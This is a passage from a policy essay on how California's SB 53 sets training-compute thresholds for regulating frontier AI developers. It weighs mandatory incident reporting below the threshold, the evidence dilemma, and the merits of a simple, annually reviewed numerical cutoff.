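With light duties, the state would learn what is happening below the current threshold, though the duties wouldn't equalize costs between the laboratory and the leader if the laboratory spent too little to reach the full tier. SB 53 only encourages developers to report critical incidents with models below the threshold, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Making those reports mandatory above 10^25 would cost a developer almost nothing if it had no incidents. The distiller,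 at 3 × 10^24, would still be exempt, and other developers could avoid the requirement by staying just under 10^25, though they would have little reason to.

Better information would help with what the Carnegie Endowment's November 2026 report calls an evidence dilemma. Singer and colleagues warn that acting too early could entrench ineffective policies, while waiting could leave the public exposed to serious risks. They advise California to treat the choice of which companies to cover as one of the early decisions that will shape how it manages risk for years. SB 53 is supposed to ease the dilemma by producing evidence, but most of that evidence comes from developers already above the threshold, so California will know least about the developers it might add by lowering it.

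### The case for a simple number

Any numerical threshold will subject some nearly identical models to different rules. The Institute for Law & AI accepted this in its 2025 comments to California's working group, writing that there is usually no sudden change at "some talismanic number" but that governments set thresholds in every other field anyway. A driver just below the legal alcohol limit is about as dangerous as one just above it, but a limit is much easier to enforce than a rule against driving badly.

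With a simple numerical threshold, a small company can tell that it is exempt without hiring anyone. A start-up planning a training run of 10^24 operations only has to compare that figure with the threshold. It would need an evaluation under a capability test, and might never be certain of its status under designation. A fixed number also gives companies and officials less to argue about, which favors small developers because they can afford fewer lawyers and lobbyists.

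In its yearly review of the thresholds, the California Department of Technology must consider whether developers can determine before training whether the law will cover them, how complicated that determination is, and whether outsiders can verify it. Compute does well on the first two criteria but is hard for outsiders to verify. Anyone with access to a released model can check its benchmark scores by repeating the tests, but benchmarks do badly on the first two criteria.

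There is a good case for a simple number while the main duties are to publish documents and report incidents, because these put little burden on harmless developers covered by mistake. The case is weaker for capable models below the threshold, and it will weaken further if duties become heavier. Under Newsom's proposals, for instance, the state could order a dangerous model to be shut down immediately in an emergency. It would make little sense for that power to depend on whether the model took 9 × 10^25 or 1.1 × 10^26 operations to train.

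A simple numerical threshold can still be updated. LawAI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) defends numerical thresholds but warns that more efficient training and distillation can make them obsolete. A regulator could review the number every year, raise or lower it, and give six months' notice. Developers would then still know whether the law applied to them before most large training runs began.
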